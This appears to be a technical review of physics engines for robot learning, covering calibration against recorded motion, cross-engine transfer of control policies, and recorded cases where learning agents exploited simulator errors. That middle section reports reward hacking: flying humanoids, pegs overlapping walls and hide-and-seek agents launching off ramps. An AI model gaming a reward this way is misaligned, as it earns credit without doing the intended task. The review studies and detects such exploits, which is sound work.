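For *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues recorded a robot handling a kettle, a box of gum, a sponge, a shuttlecock and a pen. They replayed the robot's commands in MuJoCo, in Newton with its MuJoCo Warp solver, and in Isaac Sim with PhysX. They adjusted the object settings in MuJoCo, then copied them unchanged to the other engines. The table gives the error in the object's position, in millimetres, before and after the adjustment.

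| Object | MuJoCo | Newton | PhysX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 39.6 → 25.2 | 41.0 → 25.1 | 38.7 → 26.2 |
| Gum box | 12.8 → 12.2 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 11.0 → 11.5 |

Each object was recorded only once, so the engines cannot be ranked on differences of a millimetre or two. Newton's agreement with MuJoCo is unsurprising because the two share a contact model.

For the kettle, Yang and colleagues adjusted the shape, centre of mass and starting angle as well as the contact settings, and almost all of the improvement carried over to PhysX. For the sponge, however, contact settings fitted in MuJoCo raised PhysX's error from 25.5 to 525 millimetres, and the robot failed to pick the sponge up. The effect of a contact setting depends on how the engine models contact, whereas a centre of mass means the same thing in any engine.

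In PhysX, the gripper lifted the sponge once Yang and colleagues gave it its own contact settings. With those settings, refitting the friction reduced the error from 41.5 to 26.7 millimetres, although the vertical error grew. The shuttlecock and pen had rolled away before the gripper closed, so the researchers added extra rotational damping to stop them. The pen's damping was 500 per second, enough to remove over 99% of its spin in ten milliseconds. The robot could then hand the pen over, but a real pen on a table does not stop turning that abruptly.

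The same paper has a more encouraging result for free arm movement. Yang and colleagues put much more effort into modelling the motors than Collins and colleagues had, estimating the friction, armature and inertia of every joint from dedicated recordings. On a separate 33-second recording, the joint angles in MuJoCo were typically off by 0.4 to 2 degrees. Across 22 combinations of robot and task, policies' scores in simulation had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on real robots. A simulator can therefore still predict how well policies will score when its object paths are off by a few centimetres.

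In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) filmed one 3D-printed cube sliding into another and fitted MuJoCo's friction and contact settings to three recordings. On 14 other recordings, tuning reduced the average error, which combines position and rotation, by 36%, from 1.14 to 0.73.

The other 64% is partly due to measurement error. Huang and colleagues calculated the cubes' velocities from successive frames recorded at 60 frames per second, so an error of 1 millimetre in one frame changes the calculated speed by 6 centimetres per second. A simulation that starts at the wrong speed will drift away from the recording even if its physics is perfect.

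*PhyVisGen* (2026) tests Isaac Sim on a soft gripper holding a beaker, a flask and a dish. The simulated and filmed outlines of the gripper overlapped by less than 60%. The result is weak evidence about rigid contact, and the researchers who made the comparison were presenting a rival simulator.

No one appears to have published a comparison of Havok with recorded motion. The only such comparisons found for ODE are the Kinova tests by Collins and colleagues, which all ran it through V-Rep. There are no fitted impact tests of ODE like those of MuJoCo and Bullet.

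### Parameter error and model error

If better settings remove an error and also work on new motions, the error came from the settings. Only the error that remains at the best settings can be attributed to the engine's model. This remaining error is an upper limit on the model's own error, because it also includes camera errors, wrong starting speeds and mistakes in the description of the robot.

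The friction values fitted to the thrown cube show that a low error doesn't prove the settings are physically correct. Acosta and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the surface until the cube slid. Bullet matched the cube's motion best with twice that value, and Drake with little more than half. The fitted values apparently compensated for something else in how each engine treats impacts, so entering the measured value would have made the simulation less accurate.

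Tuning can hide a programming fault. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, a strict limit on how fast PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart kept the cans in their baskets, but the engine still detected overlaps that did not exist. The limit would also slow the engine's response to real overlaps, so a policy trained with it could learn to rely on contacts that separate too gently.

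## Recorded cases of controllers exploiting an engine

Most recorded exploits are easy to spot, such as a robot floating, rather than easy to miss, such as a peg overlapping the wall of its hole by half a millimetre. They come from forum posts, blogs and collections of anecdotes, which rarely give enough detail to reproduce them and often don't name the engine.

A policy is exploiting an engine error if its behaviour would no longer earn the reward in a perfect engine with the same robot, motors and reward function. Strange behaviour that would still earn the reward comes from a fault in the task.

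### Bullet: a flying humanoid and a peg inside a wall

In 2021, the PyBullet user tingxfan trained a humanoid that learned to fly. tingxfan described the learning algorithm as curiosity-driven in *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*. Such algorithms usually receive a bonus for reaching situations they predict badly. A simulation that breaks down is hard to predict, so such a bonus could reward the breakdown.

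Two other users replied that they had the same problem. LocknutBushing's robot shot into the air whenever it began to fall over. That sounds like plain instability, since the post mentions no reward for doing so. The other, francevezzi, was training a four-legged robot to jump, but it learned to fly instead, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity.

Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, answered that a humanoid "can have issues if you are not careful". He suggested the cause might be joints hitting their limits, excessive forces or torques, or too large a time step. He advised reducing the torques and the time step, but nobody in the thread reported whether this worked.

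A short calculation shows how the three causes fit together. In one time step h, a motor with torque τ turns a limb of inertia I, starting from rest, through an angle of

Δθ = h²·τ/I.

With a torque of 100 newton-metres and an inertia of 0.1 kg·m², the limb turns 0.9 degrees in a 4-millisecond step and 15 degrees in a 16-millisecond step. If the joint starts just short of its limit and the engine applies the limit only after the joint has passed it, the engine must then push the limb back, and too strong a push gives the limb energy that the motor did not supply. Halving the torque halves the overshoot, and halving the time step cuts it to a quarter.

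The forces inside a robot come in equal and opposite pairs, so once a humanoid's feet leave the floor, its centre of mass should accelerate downwards at 9.81 metres per second squared whatever its limbs do. A humanoid that takes off impossibly fast but then accelerates downwards at this rate has gained energy. Extra energy can't hold it up, so one that hovers has gained momentum, which is possible in joint coordinates because integration errors can change the total momentum. The posts contain no measurements of the humanoids' paths, so they don't show which error the policies exploited.

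In *Midas*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a more controlled comparison using their own simulator, also called Midas, which prevents solid parts from overlapping. They trained a gripper to lower a cylinder with a radius of 35 millimetres into a container with an inner radius of 40 millimetres, once in Midas and once in PyBullet, with the same learning algorithm. The reward favoured downward movement inside the container and added a bonus of 100 to 200 points for reaching the target depth, depending on how quickly the cylinder got there.

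After about 20 rounds of training, the policy succeeded in over 90% of attempts in Midas and about 75% in Bullet. After 30 rounds, Chen and colleagues ran 200 tests and recorded where the cylinder ended up each time it reached the target. An upright cylinder fits inside the container only if its horizontal distance from the container's axis satisfies

√(x² + y²) ≤ 40 − 35 = 5 millimetres.

Every recorded position in Midas met this condition, but 95% of those in Bullet did not, so the cylinder overlapped the container wall in nearly all of Bullet's successful insertions.

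This is the closest thing to a controlled count of exploits in any of the five engines, but it leaves some doubt about what the policy gained. In a perfect engine, the wall might have stopped the cylinder, or it might have guided it towards the middle and let it succeed anyway. The Bullet positions were also offset far from the container's axis, possibly because of a misplaced collision shape. The policy trained in Bullet succeeded less often, so overlap was no advantage overall.

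Overlap clearly caused a failure in another of their tests. A gripper picked up a cup with walls 2 millimetres thick, and in Bullet one jaw went through the wall. When the gripper opened, the cup stayed stuck to it.

### MuJoCo: an overflowing cheetah and runaway ramps

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of learning systems that met the literal terms of their task but not its purpose, includes a half-cheetah simulated in MuJoCo. The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged figure rewarded for running forwards. Its attempts to run fast ended in an overflow error, which happens when a number grows too large for the computer to store.

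The list traces the case to *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Zhang and colleagues. Nathan Lambert, who worked on that paper, describes the case in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*. The cheetah's algorithm was model-based, meaning that it learned to predict the simulation and used those predictions to choose actions. The researchers had tuned its settings, and Lambert treats the result as over-optimisation, in which odd features of a simulator lead to powerful behaviour.

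Neither account gives the time step, the integrator or a fix. The overflow shows that the simulation broke down, but not which error let the speed climb so high.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek game also ran on MuJoCo. Teams of simulated agents played as hiders or seekers in a space with movable boxes and ramps. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists four surprising behaviours, two of which probably relied on contact errors. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by exploiting the contact physics, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Soft contact may explain the first, since a hard enough push can drive one object deep into another, but the list does not give the exact error.

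The other two behaviours had different causes. Seekers "surfed" by standing on a box, gripping it and moving it towards the hiders. They could do this because the designers let agents move by applying a force to themselves, without pushing off from anything. MuJoCo correctly calculated the effect of that force, although a real person standing on a box could not move it this way. Some hiders also took a box and ran away with it endlessly, which the designers stopped by adding a penalty for leaving the play area.

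A large contact error does not always help a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting positions in LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that runs on MuJoCo, placed objects up to 37.7 millimetres inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushed these objects out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they came to rest before the policy acted. The policy tested, π0.5, succeeded in 96.2% of the attempts that began from these positions and 94.8% of the others.

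### PhysX: overlapping pegs and lucky cans

Assembly tasks leave little room for contact errors. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained policies in Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's PhysX-based training software, to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. If the simulator let a peg overlap the wall of its hole by 1 millimetre, more than the whole clearance, the peg could enter at an offset where a real one would jam.

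Tang and colleagues tried to remove the incentive. In each training attempt, their software took 1,000 points on and inside the peg and found the greatest depth, d, that any of them reached inside the walls of the hole. If d exceeded 1 millimetre, the learning algorithm ignored the attempt. Otherwise, the software multiplied the total reward by

1 − tanh(d/ε),

where ε sets how quickly the reward falls as the overlap grows. If ε were 1 millimetre, for example, an overlap of half a millimetre would leave 54% of the reward.

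They then tested each policy in 5,000 simulated attempts and counted successes under several limits on overlap. The policy trained with both measures succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of attempts, whether they counted every success or only those with less than half a millimetre of overlap. Policies trained with one measure or neither never succeeded in more than 40% of attempts.

Tang and colleagues warn that learning algorithms can exploit inaccurate collisions, but these numbers do not show a policy doing so successfully. A policy that had learned to exploit them should score well when every success counts and badly when only clean successes count. The policy trained without the repair scored badly both ways, so overlaps seem to have disrupted learning more than they provided a shortcut. Policies trained with the repair also worked in the physical world, where the complete robot system succeeded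 in 83% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task.

PhysX has also produced accidental successes. When a can flew out of a basket in RoboTwin, this usually turned a correct placement into a failure, but some cans landed back inside. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, a contact error threw an object during 19 of the successful attempts by the policy LingBot-VA.

To test whether the error decided the result, the researchers rebuilt each scene and replayed the recorded motor commands. From 0.1 seconds before the error to 0.2 seconds after it, they limited how fast PhysX could push the thrown object out of an overlap. The limit turned 10 of the 19 successes into failures and 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with such an error into successes. It changed no results in 133 attempts without an error.

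These ten successes depended on faulty physics, but the policy probably had not learned to exploit it. Models like LingBot-VA usually learn by imitating demonstrations, not by searching for reward in a simulator. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning, failed in the same way. The replay is also limited because the robot repeats its old commands and cannot react when the object moves differently.

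Another PhysX error let objects stick to an open gripper in RoboLab, a different set of tasks. An automatic check flagged 179 of 4,800 attempts. The researchers inspected 20 of these and found that the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it in 10. A policy could use this error to carry objects without gripping them. But excluding the flagged attempts slightly raised the success rate for the two policies tested, so sticking hindered them more than it helped.

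### ODE: exploding joints and evolved creatures

Many of the most famous exploits come from digital evolution, in which a program randomly changes a population of simulated creatures and keeps the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved. Its best physics exploits came from simulators other than ODE.

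In 1994, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulation that used a simple Euler integrator. Some twitched small body parts very quickly, and the resulting integration errors propelled them through the water at high speed. If the integrator was explicit Euler, faster twitching would have produced much larger errors. At 60 steps per second, the energy of a spring oscillating at 10 radians per second grows fivefold each second, and at 30 radians per second it grows more than 600,000-fold. Other creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a collision error that threw them into the air. Sims fixed both faults, and the creatures then evolved legitimate ways of moving.

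Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have very few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between steps, and the engine's correction pushed those cells up, which made the robots vibrate across the ground.

A cell moving down at speed v can sink by up to h·v, where h is the time step, before the engine detects the floor. If the floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, it can add up to ½·k·(h·v)² of spurious energy. Doubling the time step quadruples that maximum. The fix was to increase damping at the ground, raise the minimum body size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

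When Taylor and Massey (2001) reviewed such work in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, ODE was not yet an obvious choice for it. They had used an engine called MathEngine, and other researchers in their list had written their own simulators.

The best evidence on ODE is a general remark from a team that had used Bullet, ODE and DART. In *20 Years of Reality Gap*, Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) write that evolved robots commonly "explode", breaking their own joints because this lets the main body travel at high speed. They don't say which engine was involved, but ODE or the older form of Bullet is more likely than DART, because joints cannot separate in DART's joint coordinates.

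This could work through the error reduction parameter (ERP). With an ERP of 0.2 and a time step of 10 milliseconds, the solver sets a target speed of 1 metre per second for closing a 5-centimetre gap in a joint. The joint pulls the body and the limb equally in opposite directions, so their total momentum stays the same. But a reward for the body's speed doesn't count the limb's motion in the other direction.

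Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis's remedy was to avoid the parts of the simulation that could not be trusted. They tested a few behaviours on the real robot, trained a second program to predict which others the simulator would get right, and selected behaviours with both a high simulated score and a high predicted accuracy. On a four-legged robot, the simulated and real scores of good behaviours then differed by less than 10%, compared with more than 100% when they transferred the behaviour with the best simulated score. Some of the larger gap probably came from over-tuning, not exploits.

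Evolution does not always produce an obvious exploit, even after a long search. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon evolved walking creatures in 15 runs of 500,000 cycles and reported no engine errors. They describe their settings in ODE's terms but do not name the engine. Their ERP was only 0.015, so at their time step of 10 milliseconds the same 5-centimetre gap would close at 7.5 centimetres per second. They also limited the force and speed of the motors.

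Even so, some of their creatures, the "bouncers", moved by shaking their joints very quickly, much as Sims's swimmers had. Miconi and Channon give no energy measurements, so the bouncers may have been jumping skilfully or exploiting the engine undetected.

No recorded case involving Havok has turned up, but few people train policies in it.

### Correct physics with the wrong reward

Collections of exploits often mix engine errors with badly specified tasks. In one example from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a robot arm that had to slide a block to a target on a table learned to move the table instead. Friction carried the block along, as it would in reality, so a more accurate engine would not remove this behaviour, though fixing the table to the floor would.

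The same is true of a case that probably ran on ODE. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some grew a tall pole with a heavy head, kicked the foot of the pole upwards and fell over. This raised that block almost ten times as far as an ordinary jump. *Specification Gaming Examples* dates the case to 2008, and *Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (2007) names ODE as the physics engine in Krcah's software. The trick did not depend on an engine error, since a real pole would also topple and lift its foot.

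In a similar case in PyBullet, the Minitaur, a four-legged robot, had to carry a ball on its back without dropping it. The robot let the ball fall into a leg joint, where the ball stayed while the robot wiggled across the floor.

### The cases by engine

| Engine | Recorded case | Likely error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | A humanoid and a four-legged robot learned to fly | Joint limits, large torques or a large time step | Weak: user reports without measurements |
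| Bullet | A cylinder overlapped the container in 95% of recorded successes | Poor collision handling, or a misplaced collision shape | Moderate: a controlled test by the developers of a rival simulator |
| MuJoCo | A half-cheetah reached speeds that caused an overflow | Unknown | Good that it happened, weak on the cause |
| MuJoCo | Hide-and-seek agents removed ramps or used them as launchers | Contact errors | Good that it happened, weak on the cause |
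| PhysX | Pegs overlapped their holes during training | Overlap larger than the clearance | Good for disrupted learning, weak for an exploit |
| PhysX | Ten successful attempts at container tasks became failures when researchers replayed them with a limit on separation speed | False contacts | Strong that the error mattered, but probably accidental |
| ODE or Bullet | Evolved robots broke their joints to gain speed | Joints that separate and then close too fast | Weak: a general remark by experienced users |
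| Havok | None found | Unknown | None |

### Why counting cases is misleading

It is tempting to conclude from this table that Bullet and MuJoCo are easier to exploit than ODE or Havok. But the number of recorded cases depends on three things:

cases = N × p × r

Here N is the number of training runs in an engine, p is the chance that a run produces an exploit, and r is the chance that someone notices the exploit and publishes it. Suppose p is 1% and r is 10% for each of two engines. If researchers do 10,000 training runs in the first engine and 10 in the second, the first should produce ten published cases and the second probably none.

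Some of the engines were used much more than others. Researchers commonly tested learning algorithms on the control tasks in OpenAI's Gym, which required a MuJoCo licence. OpenAI later released Roboschool, which offered free Bullet replacements for eight of those tasks. MuJoCo and PyBullet were also the main engines named in Tang and colleagues' review of attempts to transfer robotic assembly policies from simulation to real robots, which cited six studies for MuJoCo and three for PyBullet.

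Some exploits are also more likely to be published than others. A flying humanoid makes an entertaining video, while a peg that overlaps its hole by a millimetre may go unnoticed unless someone measures it. Bullet's users could also easily report problems to the engine's author on its public forum.

An absence of cases says little without a known number of attempts. If n independent runs produce no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as

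1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For Miconi and Channon's 15 runs, this limit is 18%, even if none of the bouncers was cheating. It takes about 300 clean runs to bring it down to 1%. For Havok, n is close to zero, so its clean record is no evidence of safety.

### What a fair ranking would need

A fair comparison of engines would give each one the same task, including the robot's masses, motors and reward. When OpenAI adapted existing tasks for Roboschool, it made the ant heavier, changed how the two-legged walker moved, and subtracted a more realistic measure of energy use from the humanoid's reward. Any of these changes, rather than the engine, could explain a difference in exploits between Roboschool and the original tasks.

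The learning algorithm and the search effort would also have to match, including the number of training attempts and separate runs and the time spent tuning the algorithm. Tuning is a concern because the half-cheetah case appeared after researchers had tuned the algorithm on a standard task.

Each engine should run with both its default settings and stricter ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and softness of constraints determine which errors a learning algorithm can find. But strict settings can spoil the task. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* limited PhysX's separation speed to 1 metre per second throughout, and LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%.

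Finally, the experiment would have to count unphysical gains in the same way everywhere. Friction and damping can only remove energy, so if nothing outside the robot does work on it, then

ΔE ≤ W,

where ΔE is the change in its total mechanical energy, including any energy stored in springs, and W is the work done by its motors. A gain above this limit, beyond a small allowance for rounding, has no physical source. Further checks would cover momentum during flight and overlap at the moment of success. The experimenters could then replay each suspicious attempt with the error removed and see whether the reward disappears.

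People would still need to review what automatic checks flag. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* describes a check that flags objects that move suddenly after a contact, unless gravity or the robot can explain the motion. For instance, an object that drops 10 centimetres should reach 1.4 metres per second, so the check ignores it unless it exceeds 2.1. Reviewers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on one RoboTwin task, but they confirmed fewer than a third on RoboLab and another set of tasks, RoboDojo.

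No published study appears to meet all these requirements for even two of the five engines. Chen and colleagues matched the task and the learning algorithm, but compared Bullet only with their own simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* found contact errors in 80 of 2,060 attempts by LingBot-VA on PhysX, compared with 7 of 700 on MuJoCo. But the tasks and policies differed, and most of the PhysX errors occurred in five tasks with thin-walled containers.

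Tests run without a controller can reveal an engine's errors, but not whether a controller would exploit them. No controller was involved when the cube rolled one time too many in ODE. When the same can started out overlapping its basket in different engines, it flew out far more often in PhysX than in MuJoCo, but to exploit this, a learning algorithm would have to find a way to create the overlap and earn reward from it.

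## Simple control tasks moved between MuJoCo, Bullet and ODE

*Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) tested whether policies trained in one engine work in another without retraining, using five standard control tasks. Many of the policies failed in the new engine, some within a fraction of a second. Much of that failure probably came from differences between the versions of each task rather than from the engines' physics.

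### Five tasks and 2,400 policies

In cartpole, a policy balances a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track. The inverted pendulum is similar, but its motor's force can vary smoothly. The double pendulum adds a second pole on top of the first. The half-cheetah and the four-legged ant have to run forwards.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used existing versions of each task. Cartpole had a Bullet version, an ODE version and the one in OpenAI's Gym, which calculates the motion from a few hand-coded equations instead of using a physics engine. The other four tasks had a Bullet version and a MuJoCo version. The study did not include PhysX or Havok.

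For each version, the researchers trained policies with two or three standard learning algorithms, using 100 seeds per algorithm to vary the random choices made during training. They ran each of the resulting 2,400 policies 100 times in every version of its task. All the policies used a neural network of the same small size, and the researchers didn't tune the algorithms to the tasks. With 100 seeds, the statistical uncertainty in an average score is about a tenth of the spread between seeds, so chance can't explain the large gaps in the results.

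### Cartpole

Cartpole gives one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The table shows the average scores of policies trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym's equations | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 194.8 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Gym's equations | 18.1 | 193.2 | 75.6 |
| ODE | 22.5 | 118.0 | 195.0 |

Every group of policies scored close to perfect in the simulator it was trained in. Policies moved between Gym and ODE kept some of their skill, but policies moved into or out of Bullet lost nearly all of it. Policies trained with DQN, an older algorithm, showed the same pattern but scored lower in their original simulator. Scores also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. About half of the DQN policies trained in ODE reached the maximum score in Gym, while others trained the same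 way dropped the pole.

The Bullet failures are surprising because cartpole involves no contact, so soft contact, friction pyramids and unfinished contact solving can't be responsible. The integrators may differ, but at Gym's time step of 0.02 seconds, switching from explicit to semi-implicit Euler has about the same effect as shifting the pole's reported angle by one step. A policy that can balance a pole for four seconds should usually still work after that change, but the Bullet-trained PPO policies lasted half a second in Gym.

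A short calculation shows how bad some of these scores are. Suppose a policy ignores the pole and always pushes the cart in the same direction. In Gym's equations, the pole starts to tip with an angular acceleration of

F/(M·l·(4/3 − m/M)) = 10/(1.1 × 0.5 × (4/3 − 0.1/1.1)) = 14.6 radians per second squared,

where F is the push, M the total mass, m the pole's mass and l half its length. Gravity then speeds up the fall, and the pole passes the failure limit of 12 degrees on about the ninth step. DQN policies scored 10.4 when moved from Bullet to Gym and 8.9 when moved from Gym to Bullet, so they did about as well as a policy that pays no attention to the pole.

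### Differences in the environment code

A policy moved from Gym's cartpole to PyBullet's could keep pushing in one direction if the two versions list its inputs in different orders. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* gives Gym's order as cart position, cart velocity, pole angle and pole angular velocity. PyBullet's code appears to list the pole's angle and angular velocity before the cart's position and velocity. PyBullet's version has the same number of inputs and actions, as CodeProject's *Teaching a Robot to Walk with AI* (2020) shows, so a policy from Gym still runs in it without an error message.

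A Gym policy running with that order would treat the cart's movement as the pole's. When the cart moved right, the policy would react as if the pole were falling right and push the cart further right. The cart would speed up, and the policy would treat this as a worse fall and push again. It would keep pushing in one direction and score about 9.

This explanation is likely but unproven, because Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro don't say which Bullet version of cartpole they used. Anyone with the trained policies could check it by rearranging four numbers.

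The ODE version must differ from Gym's in some other way, because Bullet-trained DQN policies averaged only 6.0 in ODE. In Gym's version, the pole stays up for eight steps, or seven with semi-implicit Euler, even from the worst permitted starting position with a constant push in the worst direction. An average of 6.0 therefore requires a stronger push, a longer step, a tighter failure limit or a wider range of starting positions. Such a difference could explain why policies moved between Gym and ODE lost some but not all of their skill.

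A moderate difference in the push alone probably would not cause such quick failures. In the German student report *Sim-To-Sim Gap des Cartpole Environments*, Bauer trained three cartpole policies and then randomly varied the strength of the push, at the widest setting from zero to twice its normal value. This had little effect on the policies. Random changes to the masses and the pole's length, and noise in the inputs, did more harm once they were large enough.

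The Bullet versions of MuJoCo tasks may differ from the originals in similar ways. One early collection, *bullet-gym*, describes its tasks as alternative implementations. Making such versions, like making Roboschool, required rebuilding each robot and deciding how to define its inputs and rewards. The MuJoCo versions have also changed. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announces a new set with bug fixes.

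### Results for MuJoCo and Bullet

The next table gives the average scores for the other four tasks. SAC, TD3, DDPG, VPG and TRPO are also learning algorithms. Scores can be compared only within a task.

| Task and algorithm | MuJoCo-trained, in MuJoCo | MuJoCo-trained, in Bullet | Bullet-trained, in Bullet | Bullet-trained, in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, SAC | 199.5 | 130.2 | 152.8 | 2.4 |
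| Pendulum, TD3 | 198.9 | 111.6 | 182.0 | 2.4 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 17.3 | 104.9 | 174.5 | 6.0 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,709 | 1,141 | 1,855 | 95 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,762 | 401 | 1,488 | 112 |
| Half-cheetah, VPG | −1,004 | −879 | −486 | −1,794 |
| Half-cheetah, TRPO | −1,490 | −1,153 | −452 | −1,985 |
| Ant, TD3 | 600 | 345 | 2,012 | −1,407 |
| Ant, SAC | 138 | 448 | 956 | −155 |

This section gives the score of MuJoCo-trained TRPO policies on the half-cheetah task in Bullet as −1,153, but the table in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* prints it as +1,153. The table must be missing a minus sign, because the paper's text describes the score as slightly better than the −1,490 the same policies scored in MuJoCo, and puts most of the individual scores between −500 and −3,000.

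We can learn little about transfer from the half-cheetah results, because none of the policies had learned to run. Gym rewards a half-cheetah for its forward speed and subtracts a penalty for using its motors, so one that does nothing scores about zero. Every group of policies had a negative average, even in the engine it was trained in. The policies moved from MuJoCo to Bullet failed in both engines, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro count the move as a success because the two scores are similar.

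On the inverted pendulum, Bullet-trained policies did worse in MuJoCo than a policy that did nothing. In Gym's *Inverted Pendulum*, the pole starts within 0.01 radians of upright, and the attempt ends when it leans by more than 0.2 radians. Left alone, Gym's 0.6-metre pole takes at least 0.6 seconds to fall that far, or about 15 actions of 0.04 seconds each. The Bullet-trained SAC and TD3 policies lasted 2.4 actions on average, so they must have knocked the pole over with hard pushes.

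A wrong input order or a difference in sign or motor strength could cause this. Gym's MuJoCo pendulum accepts motor commands from −3 to 3, while a Bullet model of the same pendulum in rhaps0dy's *Bullet CartPole simulation files* (2017) accepts only −1 to 1. If both versions multiply the command by the same factor, a policy trained in the MuJoCo version has its strongest pushes cut to a third in the Bullet version.

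For the double pendulum, a later version of Gym's code, *gym/envs/mujoco/inverted_double_pendulum_v4.py*, gives the reward per step as

10 − 0.01·x² − (y − 2)² − 0.001·v₁² − 0.005·v₂²,

where x and y are the sideways position and height of the upper pole's tip, and v₁ and v₂ are the angular velocities of the joints. With both poles upright and still, y is 1.2 metres, so each step earns 9.36 points and 200 steps earn 1,872. The Bullet-trained PPO policies were therefore almost perfect at home, with 1,855 points, but lasted only about ten steps in MuJoCo. If Bullet's version uses the same reward, the MuJoCo-trained ones lasted about 120 steps there.

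The same code also passes constraint forces to the policy as inputs. MuJoCo's solver computes these forces, and another engine may calculate them differently or not supply them at all. Such a difference would change the policy's inputs directly only because the task's designers chose to include values from inside the simulation.

### Is MuJoCo the best engine to transfer from?

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from and that no algorithm produced policies that transferred out of Bullet. In their discussion, though, they list the half-cheetah as transferring in both directions. For the ant, they support their conclusion by comparing a policy's score in the new engine with its score in the engine it was trained in. Ants trained with TD3 in MuJoCo scored 600 there and 345 in Bullet, keeping about 60% of their original score.

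This comparison is misleading when the two versions differ in difficulty or reward, so it is more useful to compare the transferred policies with policies trained in the engine where both are tested. In Bullet, TD3 ants trained there scored 2,012, and TD3 ants trained in MuJoCo scored only 17% of that. MuJoCo-trained SAC ants scored 47% as much as Bullet-trained ones, even though their score more than tripled when they moved from MuJoCo to Bullet.

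On the pendulums, MuJoCo-trained policies tested in Bullet reached between 27% and 85% of the Bullet-trained score. Bullet-trained policies tested in MuJoCo reached 6% or less of the MuJoCo-trained score, except for DDPG on the single pendulum, where the MuJoCo-trained policies had barely learned the task. Training in MuJoCo may produce more general skills, or the Bullet versions of the tasks may be easier. An experiment with only two engines cannot distinguish between these explanations.

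The DDPG results on the single pendulum favour the second explanation. The policies trained in MuJoCo scored 17.3 there, about as much as doing nothing. In Bullet they scored 104.9, close to the 111.6 of the TD3 policies, which had mastered the MuJoCo version. If skill learned in MuJoCo explained the good scores in Bullet, the TD3 policies should have scored far higher there than the DDPG policies. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro give no Bullet scores for untrained policies, so it is unclear how much of the 105 to 130 points requires any skill.

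For the ant, unequal inputs could produce the whole pattern. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro write that most of the inputs in Bullet's version are dummy variables, and that they expected poor transfer to MuJoCo for this reason. Suppose the dummy values are always zero. During training, the change in the weight w attached to an input x is proportional to x:

Δw ∝ δ·x,

where δ is the error signal reaching that part of the network. When x is always zero, the weight keeps its random starting value. In MuJoCo, the same inputs carry real measurements, and the untrained weights turn them into random disturbances to the motor commands. A MuJoCo-trained ant that moves to Bullet only loses some information. Transfer would be worse from Bullet to MuJoCo even if the two engines calculated identical motion.

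The cartpole results are also a reason not to treat ease of transfer as a property of an engine. Policies from other engines transferred easily to Bullet's pendulum, but Bullet's cartpole was the hardest version to transfer to. The study had no MuJoCo version of cartpole, and no policy moved between MuJoCo and ODE. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that policies moved more successfully from these MuJoCo tasks to these Bullet tasks than the other way.

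### A worse start than no training

*Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning* (Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel, 2017) used tasks with the same inputs and actions in MuJoCo and DART, including a one-legged hopper. This removes one source of confusion, but the engines still modelled contact differently, and some of the physical settings differed too.

Policies trained in MuJoCo performed poorly in DART. When they were trained further in DART, policies that started there from random values overtook them. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a policy fitted to one engine may explore too little in the other and get stuck with a mediocre solution.

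Pretraining had worked much better when both simulations ran in MuJoCo. In two simpler tasks, the researchers greatly changed properties such as friction, damping and density. The pretrained policies failed at first, but reached the best performance after a few rounds of further training. The change of engine may have been harder to adapt to than the changes in these properties, but the tasks also differed. Yu, Liu and Turk later studied transfer in the opposite direction, from DART to MuJoCo.

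Some of what the policies learned in MuJoCo was still useful. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained one policy in MuJoCo and another in DART at the same time, along with a classifier that identified the engine from the robot's successive positions and velocities. Both policies earned extra reward when the classifier misidentified the engine, which pushed the DART policy towards movements that worked in MuJoCo. This sped up training in DART, although the researchers had to change the form of the extra reward before it helped. The movements apparently carried over better than the motor commands that had produced them. A hopper needs to leave the ground and land upright in any engine, but the torque this takes depends on how the engine simulates contact with the ground.

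### Walking controllers that worked in four engines

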